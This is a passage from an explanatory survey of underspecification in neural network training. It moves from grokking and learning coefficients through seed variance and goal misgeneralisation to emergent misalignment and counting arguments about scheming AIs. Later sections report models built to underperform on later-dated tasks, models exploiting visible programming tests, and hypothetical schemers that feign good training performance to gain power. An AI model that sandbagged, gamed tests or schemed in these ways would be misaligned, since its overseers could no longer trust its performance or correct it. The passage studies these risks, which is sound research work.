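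Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm in networks with different architectures, trained on different groups. But which representations a network learned, how many and in what order varied with the random seed. Around epoch 250, one network trained on reorderings of five objects learned a representation that records only whether a reordering is even or odd. It learned a second one around epoch 50,000 and used no others at the end. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that one can predict the family of algorithms a given network will learn from, but not which member it will learn.

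For modular addition, symmetry accounts for part of this unpredictability. Because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), renaming every number a as 3a leaves the addition table correct. In the network, this only permutes the input and output weights, and it turns a solution with frequency k into one with frequency 3k. If the training set contains every pair, the two solutions have the same loss, weight sizes, sharpness and learning coefficient. Since 113 is prime, multiplying by other numbers gives every other frequency in the same way, so none of these measures can explain why a network learned one frequency and not another. Which frequency it learns depends on the random starting weights and, if the training set is incomplete, on which pairs it contains.

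The irreducible representations for reorderings of five objects are not interchangeable in this way, so training could learn some systematically more often than others. Levine lists as an open problem how to use the network's width and the strength of the weight decay to derive the probability that training learns each representation of a given group.

### The learning coefficient during grokking

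Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, asked whether the local learning coefficient (LLC) distinguishes memorising from generalising solutions. Each hidden unit in their network adds a weight for input a to a weight for input b and squares the sum. Squaring lets the network multiply, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. They used p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, and trained on 40 per cent of the 2,809 possible input pairs with squared error and a little weight decay. They repeated the main experiment with 100 random seeds.

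On average, training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed, although the estimate used only training data. The trace of the Hessian followed a similar course until the network generalised. The LLC then kept falling until it levelled off, while the trace rose again. Cullen and colleagues suggest that training continued to simplify the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that still affected it.

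The measured fall does not show that degeneracy attracted the optimiser, because the network was also trained with weight decay, which could have caused both the fall and the better generalisation. The sampling used t = 30, whereas the usual rule gives about 160 for this many examples, so Cullen and colleagues rely only on the relative sizes of the estimates.

Fan and colleagues' observation that local volume shrinks during grokking is consistent with a falling LLC. They measured the volume at one permitted loss, while the LLC describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the permitted loss decreases.

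Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a region with a higher coefficient to one with a lower coefficient. Their formulas support this order only under an additional assumption. For memorisation, they fix the incoming weights at their random initial values and vary only the outgoing weights. With K hidden units and p outgoing weights per unit, the coefficient is at most pK/2. For the generalising solution, they vary all the weights, so each unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Subtracting one direction per unit for rescaling gives a coefficient of K(3p − 1)/2 if no unit is redundant.

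| Solution, with p = 53 | Distinct units | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, only outgoing weights vary | 1,024 | at most 27,136 |
| Generalising, all weights vary | 1,024 | 80,896 |
| Generalising, all weights vary | 343 | 27,097 |
| Generalising, all weights vary | 105 | 8,295 |

With all 1,024 units, the generalising solution's coefficient is about three times the memorising one's, the opposite of the claimed order. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct units, in which case that smaller number should replace K. In the table, the generalising solution's coefficient is below the memorising bound, as claimed, if at most 343 units (about a third) are distinct.

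A network could solve the task with that few units, since a construction that Levine describes gives an exact Fourier solution with 2p − 1 units, or 105 for p = 53. But the final LLC in the experiments grew in proportion to the network's width, which Cullen and colleagues take as evidence that a wide network is not just a small solution with redundant units added. A low share of distinct units is compatible with this growth if the share stays below a third at every width. Counting the distinct units in trained networks would test this.

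The comparison also mixes two parameter spaces. The procedure that estimates the LLC moves all the weights, so all the weights should be free in the memorising solution too. Counting conditions, as in Cooper's theorem, then bounds both coefficients. The training set has about 1,124 pairs with 53 outputs each, so it imposes at most about 59,600 conditions. Where the conditions intersect cleanly, the coefficient is half the number of independent conditions, so it cannot exceed about 29,800 for either solution.

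Even the complete table of 2,809 pairs allows no more than about 74,400, so 80,896 is too high for this task. The formula counts every change to the network's quadratic function, including changes that have no effect on any pair of numbers.

With random incoming weights, the 1,024 units respond independently on the 1,124 training pairs, so varying the outgoing weights alone already gives the memorising solution a coefficient of 27,136, close to the maximum. The generalising solution's coefficient cannot be much higher, and could be far lower if its regular structure makes many conditions redundant. A lower coefficient would fit the measured fall in the LLC, but the formulas do not establish how much redundancy the trained networks contain.

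### Changing the data to select an algorithm

In modular addition, a network either memorises the training examples or finds a rule. *Patterning* reports an experiment in which two rules fit the training data perfectly. Small transformers learn to judge whether the brackets in a sequence are correctly nested, as in (()()). The training set leaves out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not correctly nested, such as ))((. A network can therefore succeed by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

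The researchers tried to control the choice through the LLC. If both solutions have zero training loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient, and that coefficient depends on the training distribution. Using 30 trained networks, they estimated how giving more weight to each training sequence would change the LLC of each kind of solution. They then generated more sequences of the two types that affected one solution much more than the other:

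- "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()))). The researchers expected these to raise the LLC of the nesting solution.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones along much of the sequence, as in )()). The researchers expected these to raise the LLC of the counting solution.

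Both rules reject all these sequences, so adding them does not rule out either solution. The researchers trained 100 new networks on each version of the data, one for each combination of ten random seeds and ten shuffles of the dataset. A network that checks nesting gets a score of 1 on the omitted sequences, and one that counts gets 0.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|
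| Original | 0.310 |
| With almost nested sequences added | 0.004 |
| With almost equal sequences added | 0.497 |

The almost nested sequences led all 100 networks to the counting rule. The almost equal sequences shifted networks towards the nesting rule, but the effect was much weaker.

The researchers also measured the LLC of 15 existing networks on each dataset. As expected, the almost nested data raised the LLC of nesting solutions and barely changed that of counting solutions. The almost equal data unexpectedly lowered the LLC of every network, most of all for nesting solutions. The gap still moved in the desired direction, though not in the way the researchers had planned.

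The results also have a simpler explanation. An almost nested sequence goes wrong only at the end, where the numbers of opening and closing brackets do not match, so extra examples of this type encourage accurate counting. An almost equal sequence often has a closing bracket that comes too early, so extra examples of this type encourage a network to notice such brackets, which is part of checking the nesting. The experiment is strong evidence that data on which two rules agree can still influence which rule a network learns, but weaker evidence that the LLC explains this influence.

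*Patterning* also applies the method to Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, targeting the attention heads that look for an earlier copy of the current token. Giving no weight to the tokens most closely associated with these heads almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. Doubling or quadrupling these tokens' weight made the heads form sooner.

### Can an observer tell which mechanism a network uses?

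In the bracket task, the omitted sequences reveal which rule a network has learned. Without such a test, researchers have to examine the network's internal workings, which may support more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly.

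One common strategy for interpreting a network is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the right outputs by itself, and then assign a logical meaning to each of its units. Another common strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for groups of units that match its intermediate steps. To check a match, researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network and compare the outputs.

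Neither strategy gave a unique explanation. Many circuits computed XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several places.

XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has little to account for. A task with more inputs would exclude more explanations, but a larger network would also offer more candidates. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control what the network does, several explanations may work equally well. That may be enough for XOR, where one can test every input, but it is not enough when two explanations predict different answers on untested inputs.

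Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in both clock and pizza networks trained on modular addition, so the embeddings alone do not show which algorithm a network uses. When they isolated single circles in a pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variance in the scores and the pizza formula about 99 per cent. A researcher who tested only the clock formula might have taken it for a rough but correct description.

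The coordinates used to analyze a network can also hide its mechanism. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency because they were analyzed with waves that suit addition but not multiplication. The apparent use of so many frequencies had suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition.

Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Analyzing a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 in terms of waves in these exponents revealed that it uses a small set of frequencies and an algorithm that reduces multiplication to addition.

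### Does the lowest coefficient force the Fourier form?

The Fourier solution is simple because a person can read its algorithm from the weights. A low learning coefficient is a different kind of simplicity, and nobody has proved that the two coincide, even for modular addition. Levine poses this as an open problem for the kind of squared-unit network that Cullen and colleagues used, but with all p² pairs in the training set, so exact solutions all compute the same table and can differ only in mechanism.

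For odd p and at least 2p − 1 hidden units, there are exact solutions in which each contributing unit uses a single frequency. The problem is to prove or refute that, among all exact solutions in a closed ball around one of these in parameter space, those with the smallest local learning coefficient all have this single-frequency form, ignoring units that contribute nothing. The first case worth solving is p = 5 with nine units. A counterexample would be an exact solution in the ball that has the smallest coefficient but contains a contributing unit that mixes frequencies.

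Even a proof for Levine's problem would not fully explain the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. That network was trained on cross-entropy with weight decay and used five of the 56 available frequencies. In Levine's problem, the target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer, and a network needs every frequency to match it exactly.

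## Solutions that agree in training and differ afterwards

Most training sets, unlike the one in Levine's problem about modular addition, leave out some possible inputs. Two networks can therefore agree on all the available data, including held-out examples, and still give different answers once people use them.

### Why a held-out test misses the difference

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this is a common cause of failure in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Which one it returns can depend on settings not chosen for that purpose, such as the random seed.

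A held-out test can't detect the problem because it estimates the expected loss, which is nearly the same for all these predictors, as in model B when x₁ always equals x₂. A larger test only estimates it more precisely. Real data usually include some inputs on which the predictors differ, but often too few to affect the scores noticeably. Suppose a rare kind of input makes up one example in a thousand, and one classifier gets it right while another always gets it wrong. This lowers the second classifier's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. If the two also disagree by chance on 5 per cent of 10,000 test examples, their scores will usually differ by more than that anyway.

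Choosing the run with the best validation score doesn't help much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on one task. The top 15 per cent of runs on the validation set did only 0.09 per cent better than average on the test set. For the larger version, whose runs differed much more, validation scores predicted test scores better.

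D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong rule predicts best on the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict the diagnosis, so the best predictor for the training source had to use it, and every good run should have the same flaw. In an underspecified problem, a predictor with the right structure can do as well on the held-out test as any other.

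D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system repeatedly, changing only something like the random seed, and compared the runs on stress tests, each of which measures one behaviour, such as accuracy for a subgroup of patients or on noisy images. Runs with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently on the stress tests in every field they examined: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Data that rewarded the wrong rule would not explain these differences, because it should make all runs fail in the same way.

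In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same pattern in a speech-recognition model with two billion parameters. They adapted the model to 460 hours of clear English recordings six times, each with a different seed. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a different collection, Common Voice, they spanned 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the original collection did worst. All runs started from the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the examples and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Most of the variation in the fairness measures remained without dropout.

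### Language models that differ only in their seed

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. The 50 models that Andriushchenko and colleagues later tested for sharpness came from this set.

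On held-out examples, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and two copies agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels on average. The HANS test includes pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words although neither sentence implies the other. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The copies differed mostly on a few kinds of sentence, and were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS.

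According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that handle such sentences relatively well lie in a separate basin of the loss from those that rely on shared words. The barrier between basins coincided with a difference in the rule in this case, but models in the same basin can also compute different functions, as model B shows.

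Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the origin of such differences in pretraining. They pretrained 278 small transformers with different seeds on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, none of which included the coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples combined cities from both groups.

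The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5 per cent band. After fine-tuning, the median run scored 89 per cent on new examples of the familiar kind. On the mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, and only 15 of the 278 runs reached 30 per cent. Two of those 15 were among the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss, about as many as expected by chance.

Yang and Park then changed the networks' internal representations of the cities. In a separate version of the experiment, feeding the true coordinates into the inner layers raised accuracy on mixed examples from 17 to 90 per cent, while shuffled coordinates gave no improvement. They also trained two poor networks to copy a good network's internal activations, which raised their accuracy to 27 and 28 per cent. Training them to copy the good network's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7 per cent, although their predictions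 had moved closer to the good network's. Networks with similar outputs can therefore differ in what they go on to learn. Copying activations also improved generalisation in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but only when the activations came from deep layers.

Other behaviours vary much less. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared the grammatical judgements of language models trained with three seeds. On a learning scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, although a tenth of the conditions had gaps of 0.16 or more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model reasoned in Greek every time after each of three fine-tuning runs. But the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent across the runs, and the seed affected scores more than any change to the data or the training recipe.

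*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks the KL divergence between the next-word predictions of Pythia models trained with different seeds. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, the models' predictions moved apart even as each model improved. The larger models, of up to 410 million parameters, then slowly converged again, while the smallest hardly did. Predictions of frequent words and function words ended up closest together, and those of rare words ended further apart than before training. The seed thus seems to affect predictions less where there is more training data. The measurements used text from the same source as the training data, so they don't show whether the larger models also agree on unusual inputs.

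### How the encoding of the input can decide

A training procedure is underspecified if runs with different seeds give different results on a stress test, but it may be underspecified even if the results agree, because a bias can send every run to the same solution. A change of units in model B shows this.

Suppose the network receives cx₂ instead of x₂, so that it computes ax₁ + bcx₂. It still has one training example, x₁ = x₂ = 1, with target 1. As in any linear model with squared error, gradient descent from zero ends at the shortest solution,

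a = 1/(1 + c²),  b = c/(1 + c²),

and the second feature contributes bc = c²/(1 + c²) of the prediction.

| c | Share of the second feature | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Output for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every row of the table uses data with the same information, since dividing by c recovers x₂. The rows differ only in how that information is encoded, and the encoding determines how the model extrapolates. Flatness can't explain which solution training selects, because for a given c the curvature is 2(1 + c²) at every solution. Sampling from a Bayesian posterior wouldn't remove the effect, because with a Gaussian prior of equal variance for a and b, the posterior outputs scatter around the values in the table.

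Scaling all features to the same spread before training would set c to 1, but a feature can also gain influence by appearing in several inputs. If nine inputs carry x₂ and one carries x₁, gradient descent from zero gives all ten the same weight, and x₂ again supplies 90 per cent of the prediction. A background that fills most of a photograph may similarly gain an advantage over a small object.

### Goal misgeneralisation

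In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue something other than what training rewarded. They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases where the agent no longer does anything sensible.

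The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "move right" earned the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

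Success rates can hide whether an agent has learned to seek the coin or just to run to the right, because an agent that runs to the right touches some coins by accident. In the *CoinRun* (2023) experiments, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where it was placed at random. That was only 3.63 percentage points better than the baseline, and the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

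Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several random seeds, so comparing seeds would not have revealed the ambiguity. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, where colour was no better a guide to the goal than shape. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

They also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and higher percentages helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. More variation was needed in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until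 the region in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

Levine turns the coin game into a mathematical problem by reducing it to one dimension and training a network to imitate perfect play. For linear policies, the encoding of the input provably determines which rule the policy follows, whatever the starting weights. In a minimal example, the policy has two inputs. The first is a constant 1 for the end of the level, which is always to the right. The second is c if the coin is to the right and −c if it is to the left. The policy moves right if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive.

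If the coin is always to the right in training, every input is (1, c). With the logistic loss, the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin direction, which here is also (1, c). If the coin is on the left after training, the input is (1, −c) and its score is proportional to 1 − c². The policy then goes to the coin if c is greater than 1 and to the end of the level if c is less than 1. Adding training levels with the coin on the left changes the maximum-margin direction to (0, 1), and a policy with these weights goes to the coin for any positive c. But if such levels are rare, the weights may take many steps to converge to this direction.

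Levine adds that the standard theories of infinitely wide networks give the same answer if their assumptions about convergence hold. Nobody can yet calculate the probability that training produces "move right" in a network of finite width, even one with two hidden units, for any share of randomised levels, including zero.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a similar ambiguity into a one-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The same questions appear under both labels. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

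The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on those labelled B. The set-up is artificial, because the researchers had taught the model both policies in advance, but it shows that training can leave a model's abilities intact and still select a policy that does badly elsewhere.

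Barzdukas and colleagues also prove a result about policies that earn equal rewards. They treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies whose probabilities wᵢ are proportional to exp(ηᵢ), and let training adjust the numbers ηᵢ. Then

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the average reward of policy i and r̄ is that of the whole mixture. As long as some policies do worse, all the best ones gain, but those that start with a higher probability gain faster. An initial advantage therefore grows although the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Once only the best policies remain, rᵢ = r̄ and the probabilities stop changing.

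### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow domain can make it misbehave in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, cites a survey showing that experts had not expected this effect. The training examples fit both a narrow lesson, such as "give bad medical advice", and a general one, such as "be harmful".

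In the 2025 post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared a general and a narrow solution to the same fine-tuning task. A chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. To obtain the narrow solution, they added a penalty on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on other topics. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

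They measured efficiency by scaling the fine-tuned parameters up and down and recording the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller parameter norm. To measure stability, they replaced the fine-tuned parameters x with

√(1 − ε²)x + εy,

where y is noise perpendicular to x, and increased ε. The narrow solution's loss rose faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model turned into the general one.

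These results held for three ways of fine-tuning. Two train a pair of matrices that are multiplied together, so different parameters can produce the same change to the network. This may distort a measure of stability. The third adds a single trained vector to the network's activations and doesn't have this problem.

The general solution had a lower training loss, so implicit bias alone does not explain its advantage. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggests that the loss was lower because a narrow model must recognise medical questions before giving bad advice, and cross-entropy penalises occasional lapses heavily. Suppose the general model always gives the expected word a probability of 0.9, while the narrow model gives it 0.95 in 95 per cent of cases and 0.01 in the rest. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its loss is 0.279,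 compared with 0.105 for the general model. Another participant doubts that a capable model would often fail to recognise a medical question, and the post contains no measurement that settles the point.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing only the learning-rate schedule could lead to a less misaligned solution. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. No schedule produced a clearly less misaligned model at an equal or lower training loss. This fits the earlier finding that training needs an explicit penalty to reach the narrow solution, but the experiment covered only one dataset and a few schedules.

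The prompt used in training also affects how widely a learned behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models under different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) to show behaviours such as taking shortcuts in programming tasks or mentioning goblins. The further the prompt had moved the model's internal state from its default, the more narrowly the behaviour spread, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in another. When the researchers first trained a model to respond to an unusual prompt as it would by default, behaviours it later learned under that prompt spread further.

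### What the remedies can rule out

Adding a training example rules out only the solutions that get it wrong. A few displaced coins had such a large effect in CoinRun because solutions that followed the proxy got those levels wrong. More data of the same kind may not help. In the speech experiments, going from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings increased the variation between seeds. Going to 960 hours by adding harder recordings reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Variety may therefore matter more than quantity, although a comparison at a fixed number of recordings was inconclusive.

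More varied training also can't rule out a policy that behaves well only on what the training covers. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that underperformed on tasks dated later than any it had been trained on. After training on tasks from 2025, it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 fixed its performance on that year's tasks but not on those from 2027.

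Another approach is to train several models to differ from one another. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) did this for image tasks in *Predicting is not Understanding*. For each training example, they computed the gradient of every model's output with respect to the input, which indicates the features the model responds to. They then penalised models whose gradients pointed in similar directions. In one case, three models gave the same answers to most questions about images while relying on different parts of the image.

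In model B, the input gradient is (a, b). The solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perpendicular gradients, so the method could find them, and one more label could then show which is right. But (3, −2) and (0.4, 0.6) are also perpendicular solutions, so the method can reveal an ambiguity without finding the natural alternatives. Even if all the models it finds give the same output on a new input, a solution it did not find may give a different one.

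To avoid meaningless alternatives, Teney and colleagues penalise models for responding to changes that don't occur in natural data. They use unlabelled examples to learn which changes do occur, ideally including examples of the kind expected in use. If the only examples were model B's original inputs, where x₁ always equals x₂, the penalty would favour (½, ½) and suppress the difference one wants to find. Choosing among the resulting models also requires information that held-out accuracy on the original source can't provide, such as labelled examples from the new setting or expert knowledge.

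Constraints can help training select among solutions that fit equally well, if the developer knows which behaviour should stay the same. Zhao, Wu and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep a model close to a reference version of itself. In their reinforcement-learning experiment, the share of programming answers that exploited the visible tests fell from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Such a penalty would also preserve any faults in the reference model, and it acts directly only on the data used to compute it.

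A constraint can also hide a solution without removing it. When Soligo and colleagues used a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at first, but scaling up their fine-tuned parameters brought the misalignment back. These models had learned the general solution, but the penalty had suppressed it. With a stronger penalty, scaling had no such effect.

Yang and Park exposed differences between networks by limiting how quickly the internal representations could change during fine-tuning, so that a network with a poor representation could no longer reshape it to fit the task. Accuracy on familiar examples, which had been near its ceiling for most runs, now ranged from 10 to 86 per cent. Its correlation with accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 0.51 to 0.67, making the ordinary held-out test a better, though still imperfect, guide to behaviour outside the training distribution.

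## Can one predict a trained model's goals by counting solutions?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin game to explain goal misgeneralisation. In that game, researchers could name two goals that fitted the training levels and test which one the agent had learned. Nobody can list all the goals that would fit the training of a much more capable model. Some researchers have still tried to predict which goal such a model would learn, by arguing that the unintended goals that fit vastly outnumber the intended one.

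### The argument in *Scheming AIs*

Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known version in *Scheming AIs* (2023). It concerns models that pursue goals and understand that they are in training. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of activity that the reward covers. Four kinds of model would earn a high reward:

- A "training saint" values exactly what training rewards, gold coins in the episode.
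- A misgeneralised model values something else that nearly always comes with the coins.
- A reward seeker values the reward itself.
- A schemer values something beyond the episode, and performs well in training as a way of gaining power later.

The three kinds of non-schemer need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. A schemer could earn one with many different goals, such as maximizing paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. So there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers, and other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

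Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rest his case on it. It treats every model as equally likely, although training may favour one class of models over another. Similarly, in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat it. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still earn a high reward, so without a specific reason to think training would avoid them, he gives the possibility substantial weight. He admits that this version is unprincipled and informal.

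Both versions depend on four premises, though the hazy one holds the last three more loosely:

1. Many different goals would lead to a high reward, and few of them are the intended one.
2. Some measure says how much each solution counts.
3. Training selects solutions roughly in proportion to that measure.
4. Nothing else in training favours the intended goal enough to reverse the result.

Scherlis and Belrose's formula for two regions of parameter space extends to two classes of goals, U (unintended) and I (intended):

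log [P(U)/P(I)] = log (N_U/N_I) + log (v_U/v_I) + log (D_U/D_I).

Here N is the number of goals in a class, v is the average volume of parameters per goal, and D is again the effect of training on the density of runs. The strict argument uses the first term and sets the other two to zero.

### The overfitting reply

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that networks always overfit. In one of their examples, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the training problems. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right, yet trained networks generalise.

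Networks can also represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope point to classifiers that Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained to fail on held-out data. These classifiers fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on the held-out data, where guessing would give 50 per cent and ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when one knows no reason to favour any of them. But the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle and one draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one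 picks the two end points at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Model B has the same problem. Among its solutions with a between 0 and 1, the probability that a exceeds 0.9 is 10 per cent if a is uniformly distributed, but about 3.5 per cent if a = α³ and α is uniformly distributed.

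For a neural network, however, the generating process is known. Training draws the initial weights from a specified distribution and then applies a specified optimiser. A measure over parameters is therefore much better justified than a uniform measure over goals, and the probabilities of goals must follow from the measure over parameters.

Belrose and Pope reject indifference reasoning altogether, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith estimates about 25 per cent, but for a model that is already goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than humans, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

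### Counting programs instead of functions

In the discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. They counted each function once, but if one instead counts the programs that compute each function, the counting argument no longer predicts overfitting.

Suppose programs are strings of 1,000 bits, and the computer ignores any bits a program doesn't use. A general rule takes 100 bits, so the other 900 can vary freely and 2⁹⁰⁰ strings implement the rule. Memorising the training examples takes 300 bits, leaving 700 that can vary freely and determine the outputs for all other inputs, so 2⁷⁰⁰ strings memorise. Although these strings may compute up to 2⁷⁰⁰ different functions, a random string that fits the data is 2²⁰⁰ times as likely to implement the rule as to memorise.

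Belrose objected that training searches over the parameters of a network of fixed size, not over programs of varying length. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem answers part of this objection. In it, the incoming weights of switched-off units play the role of the ignored bits. But the theorem only gives a minimum for the share of parameter space that a function occupies, so it can't show that a more complicated function occupies less.

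Counting programs rescues the form of the argument. Whether it also rescues the conclusion about goals depends on how many bits each kind of goal needs. Steven Byrnes, in the same discussion, describes counting and simplicity as two sides of one coin. "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "the goal is" followed by whatever random bits happen to come next. If the intended goal takes g bits to specify, and a schemer needs s extra bits for the reasoning that connects its goal to good performance, the odds in favour of a schemer are

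2^(g − s).

With g = 100 and s = 0, the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, which Carlsmith uses as a made-up example. But g could be much smaller. A network that predicts human text probably has to represent helpfulness anyway, and picking out one concept from a million takes only about 20 bits. If g is 20 and s is 30, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of the intended goal. Nobody has measured g or s in a real network.

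Counting bits also leaves out how much computation a program needs. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty and that this makes schemers less likely, but thinks the effect might be infinitesimal. Carlsmith regards the extra computation as a key source of hope for avoiding schemers.

The formula also assumes that a network's goal can vary while the rest of the network keeps working. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a "goal slot", because a network that keeps the flexibility to pursue any goal has fewer resources for the task it is trained on. They see goals mainly as people's descriptions of patterns in behaviour. Carlsmith replied that some goals do explain behaviour, as when he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there. But even if a model represents its goal explicitly, the goal could be so entangled with the model's skills that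 most changes to it would damage performance. In that case the bits that specify the goal couldn't vary freely, and the counting argument would be much weaker.

### Solutions that pass the held-out test

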